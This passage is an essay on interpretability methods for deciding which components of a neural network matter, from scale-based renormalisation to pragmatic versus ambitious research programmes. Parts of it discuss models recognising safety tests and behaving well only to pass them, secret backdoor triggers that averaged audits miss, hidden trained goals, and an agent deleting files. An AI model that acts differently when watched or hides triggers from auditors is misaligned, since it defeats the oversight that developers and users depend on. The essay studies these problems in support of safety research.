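Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reduced a nine-billion-parameter reward model's bias towards longer or more heavily formatted answers. They used susceptibilities to estimate how each training pair affected the model's performance, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted. It fell by about the same amount when the better answer was, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

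This shows that susceptibilities can be useful for a loss that compares whole responses, but the experiment didn't score the components of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Training on outcomes also doesn't avoid the choice that the outcome view requires. The developers made that choice when they designed the reward, and a researcher who uses the trained weights to judge importance accepts it.

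### Memorised trivia

Training also preserves facts that hardly anyone needs. If a licence notice appears in thousands of code files and a warning about a rare drug interaction appears twice, training gives far more weight to the notice, even though the warning matters more to someone asking about the drug.

Singular learning theory does put a price on memorising. In its idealised account of learning from $n$ examples, a solution with a loss lower by $\Delta L$ but a coefficient higher by $\Delta\lambda$ becomes the more probable one roughly when

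$$n\,\Delta L > \Delta\lambda\,\ln n.$$

As an invented example, suppose a fact comes up once in a million tokens, knowing it saves 10 nats each time, and storing it raises $\lambda$ by 5. After a million tokens, the gain is 10 and the penalty is 69, so leaving the fact out is better under the theory. After ten million, the gain is 100 and the penalty is 81, so storing it is better. More trivia is therefore worth storing as the data grows. Wang and Murfet also caution that ordinary training is only hypothesised, not proven, to find the solutions the theory favours.

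A defender of this view could say that the licence notice does matter, because memorising it helps the network predict its training text. That is consistent, but it makes importance depend on how often developers happened to include a text. Separating memorised details from general rules requires a further criterion, such as the scale of description.

### What training selected and what a component does now

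A component's selected function is the effect that led training to keep it, and its present role is what it does when people use the model now. These can differ. For example, training might reward a coding agent for cleaning up temporary files, and the component it kept for that purpose might now make the agent delete a configuration file that looks temporary. The selected function explains why the component exists, but an auditor needs to know about the deleted configuration file. A component can also have a present role without any selected function, as when shared weights produce a feature at a position where it was never useful.

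Sometimes the training data don't settle which function was selected. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested parentheses, but left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting. A network could then classify the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Of 100 networks, some learned one rule and some the other, and on average they classified 31% of the omitted strings correctly.

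Adding strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses raised the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution. All 100 networks trained on the new data compared the counts of opening and closing parentheses, and their average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.4%. Both rules give the right answer on every added string, so the loss alone didn't favour either. The coefficient helped predict which rule training would find, but testing on the omitted strings was needed to show how the two kinds of network differed in use.

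## The view that what matters depends on the scale of description

Training preserves both rules of grammar and memorised licence notices, and the training loss doesn't separate them. On the scale view, whether a component matters depends on how coarse a description someone wants. It matters at a given scale if its influence survives in a description that coarse, so the same component can matter at one scale and be noise at another.

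Dmitry Vaintrob, an AI safety researcher, argues that people can interpret a neural network only at a chosen level of precision. His example is the n-gram model, which predicts the next token by looking up what usually followed the last two or three tokens in a large body of text. By his account, this lookup table explains most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model. By that measure, n-grams more or less explain Llama. But an n-gram model predicts text less well than GPT-1, a small model from 2018, so the unexplained remainder contains nearly everything people use Llama for.

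At the other extreme, an explanation could try to account for every digit of every weight. Much of that detail is accidental. Training texts contain errors and are only a sample of the texts that could have existed. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Even a network that has learned a smooth function can usually only approximate it. A ReLU network, for example, has to build curves out of straight pieces.

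### From memorising to generalising

Vaintrob argues that a middle course, keeping every mechanism that lowers the loss, would keep far too much, because a network can use its spare weights to memorise single training examples, and each memorised example lowers the training loss a little. Measuring the loss on new text rules out those cases but not others. If fans have copied a line from an obscure novel onto a few dozen websites, the line will probably appear in both the training text and the test text. A circuit that stores the line would then lower the loss on the test text too, although it is far less general than the circuits for Paris or for comments in Python code.

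Vaintrob concludes that mechanisms lie on a spectrum, from those that store one example to those that a network uses almost everywhere, and that an explanation should aim for a particular place on it. He suggests ranking mechanisms by how likely the network is to depend on them in a randomly chosen piece of text. He admits that this is hard to measure, so he uses a cruder substitute, which is how precisely an explanation must reproduce the loss.

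### Degrading a model on purpose

Vaintrob proposes varying that precision by making a trained model worse in a controlled way and checking which mechanisms survive. Almost any change to the weights makes a model worse, so the method matters. He prefers to randomly sample weights that are near the trained ones and have the desired loss, using the Langevin sampler that researchers also use to estimate the local learning coefficient. He thinks checkpoints saved earlier in training are a poor choice because networks often learn narrow tricks before general rules.

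The sampler's setting $\tau$ controls the damage, because the loss rises by $\lambda/\tau$ on average. For a model with a coefficient $\lambda$ of 1,000, setting $\tau$ to 10,000 gives an average rise of 0.1 nats. The condition for when a fact is worth memorising should apply here too, with $\tau$ in place of the number of examples. A mechanism with its own coefficient $\lambda_c$, which lowers the loss by $\Delta L$, then survives roughly when

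$$\tau\,\Delta L > \lambda_c \ln\tau.$$

Suppose a grammatical rule lowers the loss by 0.05 nats and has a coefficient of 5. At $\tau = 10{,}000$, the left side is 500 and the right side is 46, so the rule survives. The rarely needed fact from the memorised-trivia example has the same coefficient but lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 nats. The left side is then 0.1, so the sampler scrambles the fact. The fact survives only when $\tau$ exceeds about 8 million, which corresponds to an average rise in loss of about 0.0001 nats.

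Researchers still have to choose how much to degrade the model. Vaintrob suggests using the gap in loss between the model and a much better one, and calling a mechanism general if it survives an increase in loss of that size. This is sensible for an old model, but there is no much better model to compare the best current ones with. Ji and colleagues also had trouble tuning the sampler, even for a billion-parameter model. Vaintrob warns that loss may not be the best measure of precision, and he proposes experiments without reporting results.

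Degrading a model also doesn't solve the problem of tangents. Component C, which only starts harmless tangents, lowers the loss more than component D, which helps get the answer right. If both have the same coefficient, the sampler scrambles D first as the degradation increases. The method separates common patterns from rare ones, but a tangent can be common and still make no difference later in the text. To discard such a tangent, a researcher needs a scale that measures distance in the text.

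### Coarse-grain, rescale, repeat

Physicists use a family of methods called renormalisation to find which details of a system affect its behaviour at large distances. Each step first coarse-grains the system, replacing many small variables with fewer, larger ones, for instance by combining neighbours. It then rescales the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one. Physicists repeat the step and track how the numbers that define the system change.

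For example, suppose we draw a list of numbers independently from a lopsided distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0.05 and a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of 1. We coarse-grain the list by adding neighbouring numbers in pairs. The sums have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so we rescale them by dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. Each round multiplies the mean by $\sqrt{2}$ and divides the skewness by $\sqrt{2}$. After ten rounds, when each number combines 1,024 of the originals, the mean has grown to 1.6 and the skewness has shrunk to 0.03.

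Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining, as the mean does, irrelevant if it shrinks, as the skewness does, and marginal if it stays about the same. Lists that start with quite different distributions end up close to the same bell curve, and only the relevant quantities still distinguish them. Physicists call this universality, and it explains why they can describe very different materials with the same few numbers.

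This definition of relevance gives more weight to small effects that always push in the same direction. For example, a component that makes every sentence slightly more flattering could be barely noticeable at any one token but dominate the tone of a long conversation. The definition gives less weight to a component that only affects the choice between two synonyms, because even a large effect at one token could have no effect on the conversation as a whole.

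### What scale-aware interpretability would require

*Renormalization Redux* proposed applying these methods to neural networks, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, by Lauren Greenspan, Vaintrob and ten colleagues, turns the proposal into a research programme. They claim only that the theory suggests useful questions and ways a simplification can fail, not that networks are renormalisable in the physicist's strict sense.

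The programme first needs a scale. One candidate is length of text, because a language model must track slow variables, such as topic, speaker and emotional tone, as well as fast ones, such as grammar. Another is depth in the network, if each layer summarises the one before. A third orders the main patterns of correlation among activations by strength. For image generators that work by removing noise, the amount of noise is a natural scale, since broad shapes appear before fine textures. Greenspan and colleagues expect that a single best scale, if there is one, will combine several of these.

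Greenspan and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of cutoff. An implicit cutoff is the finest detail that the network has learned to resolve, given its size and training. An explicit cutoff is imposed by a researcher through a tool, for example by the size of a sparse autoencoder. A small autoencoder might have a single feature for scientists where a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They argue that an explicit cutoff shouldn't be finer than the implicit one, or the tool will split up structure that the network never learned.

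The most ambitious aim is to prove a separation of scales, which means that small details can vary without changing large-scale behaviour by more than a known amount. If $X(h)$ is the large-scale quantity of interest when the activation is $h$, and $S$ is the set of changes that a researcher wants to ignore, the guarantee has the form

$$|X(h+v) - X(h)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } v \text{ in } S.$$

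Such a guarantee would be much more useful than a good average score, because it would limit how much dangerous behaviour the discarded details could contain. But renormalisation doesn't determine the observable $X$ or its error budget $\varepsilon$, which Greenspan and colleagues list among the method's inputs, along with the features and the cutoff. They also say that coarse-graining a network without a stopping point would leave only meaningless noise, so a researcher has to stop at the scale of whatever they want to measure.

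### A random walk on a network's kernel

A blog post from 2026 proposes a way to find the cutoff in the network instead of choosing it by hand. It starts from the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a network's weights link each pair of inputs. For a network $f$ with one output, the entry for inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j),$$

the dot product of the output's derivatives with respect to every weight. If it is large, a small training step on one input also changes the output for the other.

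The proposal adjusts this table so that every entry is positive and every row sums to 1. Each row then gives the probabilities of moving from one input to the others, so the table describes a random walk. A walker on it moves mostly between strongly linked inputs and can stay in one group for a long time before crossing to another. Any pattern in the walker's position that shrinks by a factor of $\mu$ per step lasts for about

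$$t = -\frac{1}{\ln\mu}$$

steps.

Suppose the inputs form two equal groups and the walker switches groups with a probability of 0.01 at each step. Information about which group it started in shrinks to 98% of its previous value at each step and lasts about 50 steps. If information about where it started within the group shrinks to 20% at each step, it lasts less than one step. Because these times are so different, it makes sense to keep the two groups and ignore the differences inside them. Additional slow patterns would produce more groups, and an input between two groups can belong partly to each.

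The same derivatives also link weights to each other, so the method can group weights into possible circuits. According to the post, averaging over all inputs may mix these groups together. A weight that works with one circuit on pictures of a 3 and another on pictures of an 8 will appear linked to both. The suggested fix is to group the inputs first, then recalculate the links for each group of inputs.

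The proposal has the advantage that its failure would be easy to see, because a network without a gap gives no clear place to cut. That may happen often. Neither Turner and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues found a gap in the quantities they measured. Those quantities differ from the walker's timescales, but the results are a reason not to expect a clean gap there either. The random walk is a tool for analysis that the network doesn't carry out, and the groups can't be assumed to be circuits until someone intervenes on them. The post presents no results from a trained network. It also measures how slow a pattern is in steps between inputs, not tokens of text, so a slow pattern needn't correspond to a lasting topic.

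### A tangent at short and long range

To apply the idea to a tangent, we can use the number of tokens between two points in a text as the scale. Suppose that the correlation between the topic at one point and the topic later falls by a factor of 0.99 with every token, and that the correlation for the content of a tangent falls by a factor of 0.9. (These factors are invented.)

| Distance in tokens | Correlation left for the main topic | Correlation left for the tangent |
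|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

At a distance of one token, the tangent predicts the text nearly as well as the topic does. After 50 tokens, the topic is still a useful predictor, but the tangent is almost useless. By the formula for timescales, the topic lasts about 100 tokens and the tangent about 9.5. The tangent should therefore count as signal when predicting the next few words, but it can be treated as noise when predicting where the text is going. The scale view is attractive because it explains why both judgements seemed reasonable without making either a mistake.

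The result depends on the method of coarse-graining. The table compares single tokens at a distance, but another method is to average each signal over blocks of text, as with the random numbers. If the two signals vary equally at single tokens, the topic signal's average over blocks of 1,000 tokens has about 9.5 times the variance of the tangent signal's average. That ratio never rises above about 10.5, however long the blocks are. Averaging therefore shrinks the tangent signal relative to the topic signal but doesn't make it vanish, as comparing distant tokens does.

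At 500 tokens the topic signal has nearly vanished too. Exponential decay gives each signal a typical lifetime, and any horizon between 9.5 and 100 tokens separates the two reasonably well. If correlations fell as a power of distance instead, each doubling of the distance would reduce them by the same factor, and no horizon would stand out.

### Information that survives a long relay

Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, develops a stricter version of the idea that what matters is the information still available far away. The theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_n$ the message after $n$ players. The mutual information between $M_0$ and $M_n$ measures how much you can learn about one from the other. By the data-processing inequality, it can't increase as $n$ grows. It also can't fall below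 zero, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit, each further player loses almost none of the remaining information. Over a long enough chain, the message therefore loses any information that the players don't pass on almost perfectly.

Wentworth then shows that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of one message always equals a function of the next. In a box of gas, the positions of the molecules soon become unpredictable, but the total energy, number of molecules and volume stay fixed. According to Wentworth, these quantities are useful summaries of a gas because we can still know them much later. He believes most of the abstractions people use have a similar origin.

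Noisy copying can also preserve information if there are enough copies. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, then throws the original away. They do the same with each new piece, so there are four pieces, then eight. The errors add a variance of $\sigma^2/2$ to the average length in the first round, $\sigma^2/4$ in the second and $\sigma^2/8$ in the third. The total never exceeds $\sigma^2$, so the average always retains some information about the original length. With only one copy per round, the variance would grow without limit. A recurring theme in an essay may survive in the same way, even if each mention of it is vague.

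A commenter on the post objected that the mathematics is close to a tautology, because it shows that uncertainty about the original message eventually stops growing but not how to find the constraints that carry the remaining information. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* restates the result for chains with finitely many possible messages. In such a chain, two successive messages are equally informative about the first exactly when, for every pair of values they can take together, both values imply the same probabilities for the first message.

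The commenter's other objection matters more for simplifying a network. The theorem concerns what increasingly distant messages reveal about a fixed original message. Someone deciding whether to discard a component instead knows about something nearby and wants to know what it will affect at many distant places. The commenter doubted that the theorem identifies which nearby details are safe to ignore.

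A transformer also doesn't have to relay information from one position to the next. The earlier text stays in its input, so an attention head can read the original question, or the remark about railway time, hundreds of tokens later. In that sense the network loses none of the tangent until the text exceeds the maximum length it can process. The tangent's influence on what the model writes does fade, but the theorem doesn't give the rate.

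### Histories with the same future

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that began in the study of chaotic systems, takes the future as its standard without requiring it to be distant. It treats two histories as the same only if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$a \sim b \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(\text{future}\mid a) = P(\text{future}\mid b).$$

Each group of equivalent histories is called a causal state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes the causal state as the minimal sufficient statistic of the past, which means it keeps all the information useful for prediction and nothing else. The definition needs no cutoff or list of outcomes, so it comes the closest of the definitions here to separating signal from noise without a human choice.

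Two histories with the same next-token prediction aren't equivalent if their predictions for later tokens differ. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). An observer who starts at an unknown point and reads "01" knows that the random digit comes next. One who reads "10" can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, which are equally likely. Both observers therefore give 0 and 1 a probability of one half. But the first knows that the digit after next will be 0, while the second gives that a probability of only one quarter. A component that distinguished "01" from "10" would score zero on next-token prediction but still help to predict the token after that.

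Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep such distinctions. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and produce a token with each move. The best predictor of such a process keeps a belief state, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. If $\eta$ is the belief state and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for producing token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then after reading $x$ the new belief state is

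$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the probabilities sum to 1.

They trained small transformers to predict the next token and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief states. One process produced two random bits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two were equal. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). So a network trained only to predict the next token kept information that matters for later tokens. The full pattern was spread over several layers and was missing from the last one, where distinctions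 that don't affect the next token are no longer useful.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the test to six open-weight language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. To check that the models used this information, they changed the part of the activations that the maps had identified. Predictions stayed about as accurate when they inserted an appropriate belief state, but became much worse when they inserted an unrelated one.

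For most processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last few letters. Balcells and colleagues could usually get better predictions from the activations than the model gave in its output, so the models seem to hold more information about the process than they use. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

Sequences of two or three letters are very different from ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that in Shai's experiments the hidden process determines the entire toy language, and sets up a more realistic test with a hidden variable inside natural-looking text. *Beliefs in feedback* gives another reason for caution, citing earlier work showing that models can pass standard tests for an internal model of the world while tracking the world's state incoherently.

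### How the two criteria treat a tangent

Suppose two histories differ only in that one contains the remark about railway time. Let $D_h$ be the KL divergence between the distributions over the text that follows each one, leaving out the next $h$ tokens. $D_h$ can't increase as $h$ grows. The two histories belong to the same causal state only if $D_0 = 0$. Wentworth's criterion, applied to the future of a text, requires only that $D_h$ approach zero as $h$ grows.

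Suppose the tangent has just ended and $D_0$ is 0.5 nats. A small divergence scales with the square of the underlying difference, so if the tangent's influence shrinks to 0.9 of its previous value with each token, $D_h$ shrinks to 0.81 of its previous value. After 50 tokens it is about 0.000013 nats. Wentworth's criterion therefore discards the tangent, but computational mechanics still treats the two histories as distinct, because the divergence is never exactly zero. The same is true of almost any difference in wording, since a writer of ordinary text can always refer back to an earlier remark. The exact definition may therefore merge hardly any histories of ordinary text.

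A researcher could relax the definition by merging histories when $D_h \le \varepsilon$. In the example, Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that the remark changes the probability of any event more than 50 tokens later by at most 0.26 percentage points, so the scales separate for this one tangent. For a difference in the main topic, where the divergence starts at the same $D_0$ but shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per token, the limit after 50 tokens is still 30 points. But the relaxed definition requires choosing a horizon $h$ and a threshold $\varepsilon$, two of the choices that the exact definition seemed to avoid.

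Neither criterion measures whether the lasting difference is important. If the tangent made the model use British spelling for the rest of the text, both would classify the tangent as signal, but an outcome measure based on the arrival time would not.

### What justifies the cutoff

The field theorist who commented on *Renormalization Redux* asked what justifies using a particular cutoff. In quantum field theory, some calculations add up contributions from arbitrarily high momenta and give infinite answers, although the measured quantities are finite. Physicists therefore stop the sum at some maximum momentum, called the cutoff. The answer then depends on the cutoff, so they adjust the constants in the theory, such as the strength of a force, until the dependence disappears and the predictions match measurements. They can defend the cutoff because they never expected the theory to hold at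 very high momenta.

Analyzing a network doesn't produce infinite answers that would show where the description fails. It is also unclear what in a network would correspond to the adjustable constants that let physicists discard a detail while keeping its average effect. Researchers who delete small components usually don't correct for the lost effect, although replacing the components with their average values partly does so.

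One reply was that a cutoff needn't be a maximum momentum. In a crystal, the spacing between atoms sets the smallest distance. In a network, applying a single layer to the distribution of neuron activations could serve as one step of coarse-graining. The field theorist accepted the crystal as an example of a cutoff. That settles what a cutoff in a network might look like, but nobody has yet shown that a network has one as clear as the measured spacing in a crystal.

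### Distance in a network

Renormalisation works well in physics partly because most things affect only their neighbours. Erbin, Lahoche and Samary, in *Nonperturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, note that the usual notions of locality may not hold for neural networks, because the inputs can be arbitrary. In a language model, two tokens can be close in the text, close in meaning, or linked by an attention head, and one doesn't guarantee the others. An open bracket may matter only when the model closes it 200 tokens later. If we assume that influence fades with distance in the text, we would discard the bracket too early.

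Greenspan and colleagues accept that a poor notion of distance could produce a simplified description that is harder to understand than the original. Even in physics, removing every other site from one standard model of a magnet gives an exact description in which distant sites interact directly. Cutting those interactions makes the description simple again but inexact. They hope the choice won't matter much, since many different schemes in physics lead to the same large-scale theory. That hope is reasonable, but the two ways of coarse-graining the tangent already gave noticeably different answers.

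Another commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether the approach assumes that networks are more uniform than they are. Measuring a tiger as if it were a gas might give its temperature, but not the difference between its liver and its brain. The reply compared a network to a metal with impurities. Physicists can treat the impurities nearest the point of interest individually and the distant ones as background noise. Similarly, someone explaining one behaviour of a network might describe a few circuits in detail and treat the rest statistically. This seems the most promising form of the proposal, although it needs a way to tell which circuits count as near to the behaviour.

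### Rare events with lasting effects

Averaging a tangent's influence at a given distance across many texts can hide rare cases in which the influence is permanent. Suppose that in 999 texts out of 1,000 the influence falls by a factor of 0.9 per token, and in the remaining one it never fades, perhaps because a coding agent deleted a file during the tangent. After 100 tokens, the average influence is about 0.001 of its original value. A cutoff of 0.01 would discard the component responsible for the influence, even though its effect hasn't shrunk at all in one text out of 1,000.

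Physicists face a related problem with dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink under coarse-graining but change the large-scale behaviour if removed entirely. Greenspan and colleagues list such features among the ways their programme could fail. They say researchers must choose observables that reveal these features, and that the guarantee should cover unlikely and catastrophic changes as well as typical ones. Both points are right in principle. But the first requires someone to suspect that deleted files matter, and on the second, Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic bound is more attainable than a strict limit on every case.

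### Evidence from large models

Much of the work on the scale view is still at the planning stage. Greenspan and colleagues propose building a toy model in which the correct hierarchy of features is known, and then a general tool that would do for scale what sparse autoencoders do for features. They acknowledge that the tool may require too much compute to run on the largest models, and that guarantees proved for simple cases may weaken in realistic ones. *Renormalization Redux* mentions encouraging results on images of handwritten digits, where renormalised descriptions predicted a network's behaviour better than the idealised theory they were meant to correct. But it says the method is unlikely to extend far beyond such images, because recognising digits requires little of the learning that makes other networks hard to understand.

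The belief-state experiments give good evidence that language models with billions of parameters keep distinctions that don't affect the next token. But nobody in those experiments coarse-grained a model, removed the components classified as irrelevant, and checked whether its long-range behaviour stayed the same.

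## Whether one measure can serve every question

Each of the five views leaves a researcher something to choose, such as an outcome, a set of contexts or a scale. Some researchers accept this because they think importance always depends on the question being asked, so the question should determine the measure and no general measure is needed. Others worry that a researcher who starts from a question will find only what they already thought to look for.

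No single ranking of components can serve everyone. Component C, which only starts harmless tangents, matters more to a company that pays by the token, while component D, which helps the model get the answer right, matters more to a traveller. But anyone could work out either ranking from a complete description of what both components do. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can get such a description and whether they should spend their time trying.

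### Letting the task decide

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team advises researchers to pick a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then measure progress with a proxy task, which is a concrete test on today's models that would convince the researchers they were closer to the goal if they passed it. The task then determines what an explanation can leave out.

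The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how little they damaged a model's predictions for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how small the error had to be or what an autoencoder with a given error could be used for. It learned more by testing its own specific predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

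The team's main example comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers there used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They understood very little of the rest of the network, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

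Nanda's team suspects that networks contain some understandable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or just to limit how much harm it could do. That is reasonable if the tail only makes answers slightly better or worse, but the tail could also include a rare dangerous behaviour.

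### Understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, the first author of the study that inserted a sparse autoencoder into GPT-4, defended the older goal of full understanding a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that it would let researchers distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. For example, a model might behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it is waiting for a chance to pursue others. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making.

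His other argument concerns future models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason not to begin with a list of expected concepts. Networks may solve problems in ways nobody would guess. People might do modular addition by carrying, but a small transformer trained on it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Someone searching that network for a carrying neuron would presumably have found none and learned little about the network.

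Gao argues, against critics, that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work. They can replace a feature's activations with the values predicted from a written explanation, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs well. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models they trained from scratch to have few connections.

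These tests also depend on which question we choose to ask. "Performs well" means performing well on a particular set of texts by a particular standard, so an explanation can pass while omitting anything that doesn't show up in those texts. Gao admits that all of the tests have flaws, and says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones.

### How the two sides answer each other

One commenter on Gao's essay argued that full understanding is impossible because models absorb too much of the world's detail for any person to hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of an answer, a researcher has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if good but fallible answers are enough.

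Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods may work only up to a point. When developers find a warning sign inside a model and train or select models to remove it, they favour models that hide the sign. Someone who understands the cause could correct it directly, and that understanding might also be harder to evade. This seems a stronger argument than the hope of complete understanding, because it requires only that deeper explanations stay useful longer than shallow ones. Neither commenter offered evidence of how much longer.

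The pragmatists respond to the worry about finding only what one looks for by arguing that discovery can itself be a task. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others tried to find it without being told what it was. Nanda's team praises the exercise but notes that the searchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team also recommends exploring without a task for a limited period, often two weeks, and still values sparse autoencoders for this.

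The ambitious side has a point here, since a researcher who explores without a question still needs some general measure to decide which of a million features to look at. The measure can be crude because a later task will test whatever the researcher finds, but a feature it ranks near the bottom will probably never be tested. Tasks can also mislead. The team's own example is a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticises the whole practice of judging these tools by a chosen metric.

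As a compromise, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training a specialised AI assistant to understand the network. One part of the assistant compresses the network's activations into a short list of concepts. Another part uses only that list to predict the network's behaviour or answer a person's questions about it. The assistant could store far more detail than a person can, and people could still ask whatever they liked. But its initial training uses ordinary web text, and that training does little to reward learning about anything in the network that web text rarely activates.

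### What an average hides

Averaging lowers the score of any component that rarely acts, like the one that led a coding agent to delete files. As a more extreme example, suppose a component acts only on a phrase that occurs in one input in a million. The phrase makes the model almost certain to write a particular command, and removing the component cuts the probability of that command to 0.7%. The divergence is about 5 nats on that input but averages 0.000005 nats over all inputs. A component that shifts every prediction by a barely detectable 0.001 nats scores 200 times higher.

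Ranking components by their largest effect solves this only if the sample includes the phrase. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 1% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3 million inputs. If someone planted the phrase as a secret trigger, ordinary text may never contain it. The component then stays inactive throughout the sample, and removing it changes nothing at any horizon.

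Researchers could keep more information by storing each component's score on every input instead of only the average. For 10,000 components and a million inputs, that is 10 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Anyone with a new question could then give more weight to the inputs that matter for it. They still couldn't learn the effect of a phrase that none of the inputs contained.

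A pragmatic researcher who suspects a trigger can set the task of finding prompts that produce the command, and on those prompts the component scores the full 5 nats. A researcher who doesn't suspect a trigger has no reason to set that task. The ambitious approach has its strongest case here, because researchers can examine the component's weights whether or not any text activates it. But an account that left the component out would raise the average loss by only about 0.000005 nats, so it would also pass the kind of test that ambitious researchers now use.

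Tools that look for features without targeting a specific question have the same limitation. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't use

Information that a model represents but doesn't use is harder still to judge, because removing it has no effect even on the right inputs. Ma and Rui found two cases in which models represented the coming rhyme at a line break but didn't use it. For someone explaining the couplet, that information is noise. But suppose a model represents how to make a toxin and has learned to refuse questions about it. Its refusals may not depend on the details of the recipe, yet those details matter to anyone asking what a clever prompt or further training could bring out. Nanda's team suggests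 testing extraction methods on this kind of knowledge.

A measure that counted everything readable from the activations would include almost any fact about the prompt, even the number of times it uses the letter "e", because the first layer's activations contain nearly all the information in the prompt. A researcher still has to specify which information would be dangerous or useful if revealed, and that again depends on the question they are asking.

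### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found information about a model's training by looking at text unrelated to that training. They examined 33 models that had been fine-tuned (given extra training) on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played a game of hiding a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. All 33 came from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

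The researchers ran each model and its original version on the openings of 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer,

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big),$$

where $j$ is the position of the token and $N$ is the number of texts. Differences specific to one text mostly cancel in the average. What remains is whatever fine-tuning added to nearly every text, so averaging reveals a constant trace just as effectively as it hides a rare trigger.

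To read the trace, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens came out. Between 20 and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. They also added the trace to a model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With the trace added, the model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a clean joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

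They then gave these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, and for 82% without sending any prompts. The best agent without the traces identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For detailed descriptions, the success rates were 30% with the traces and 1% without.

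The trace affected prediction differently on different texts. The experimenters replaced the part of the activation that lay along the trace with its value in the original model. This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text and the third slightly worse, by about as much as replacing other directions did. A researcher who kept only what helps to predict ordinary text would therefore have discarded the best evidence of what the models had been trained to do.

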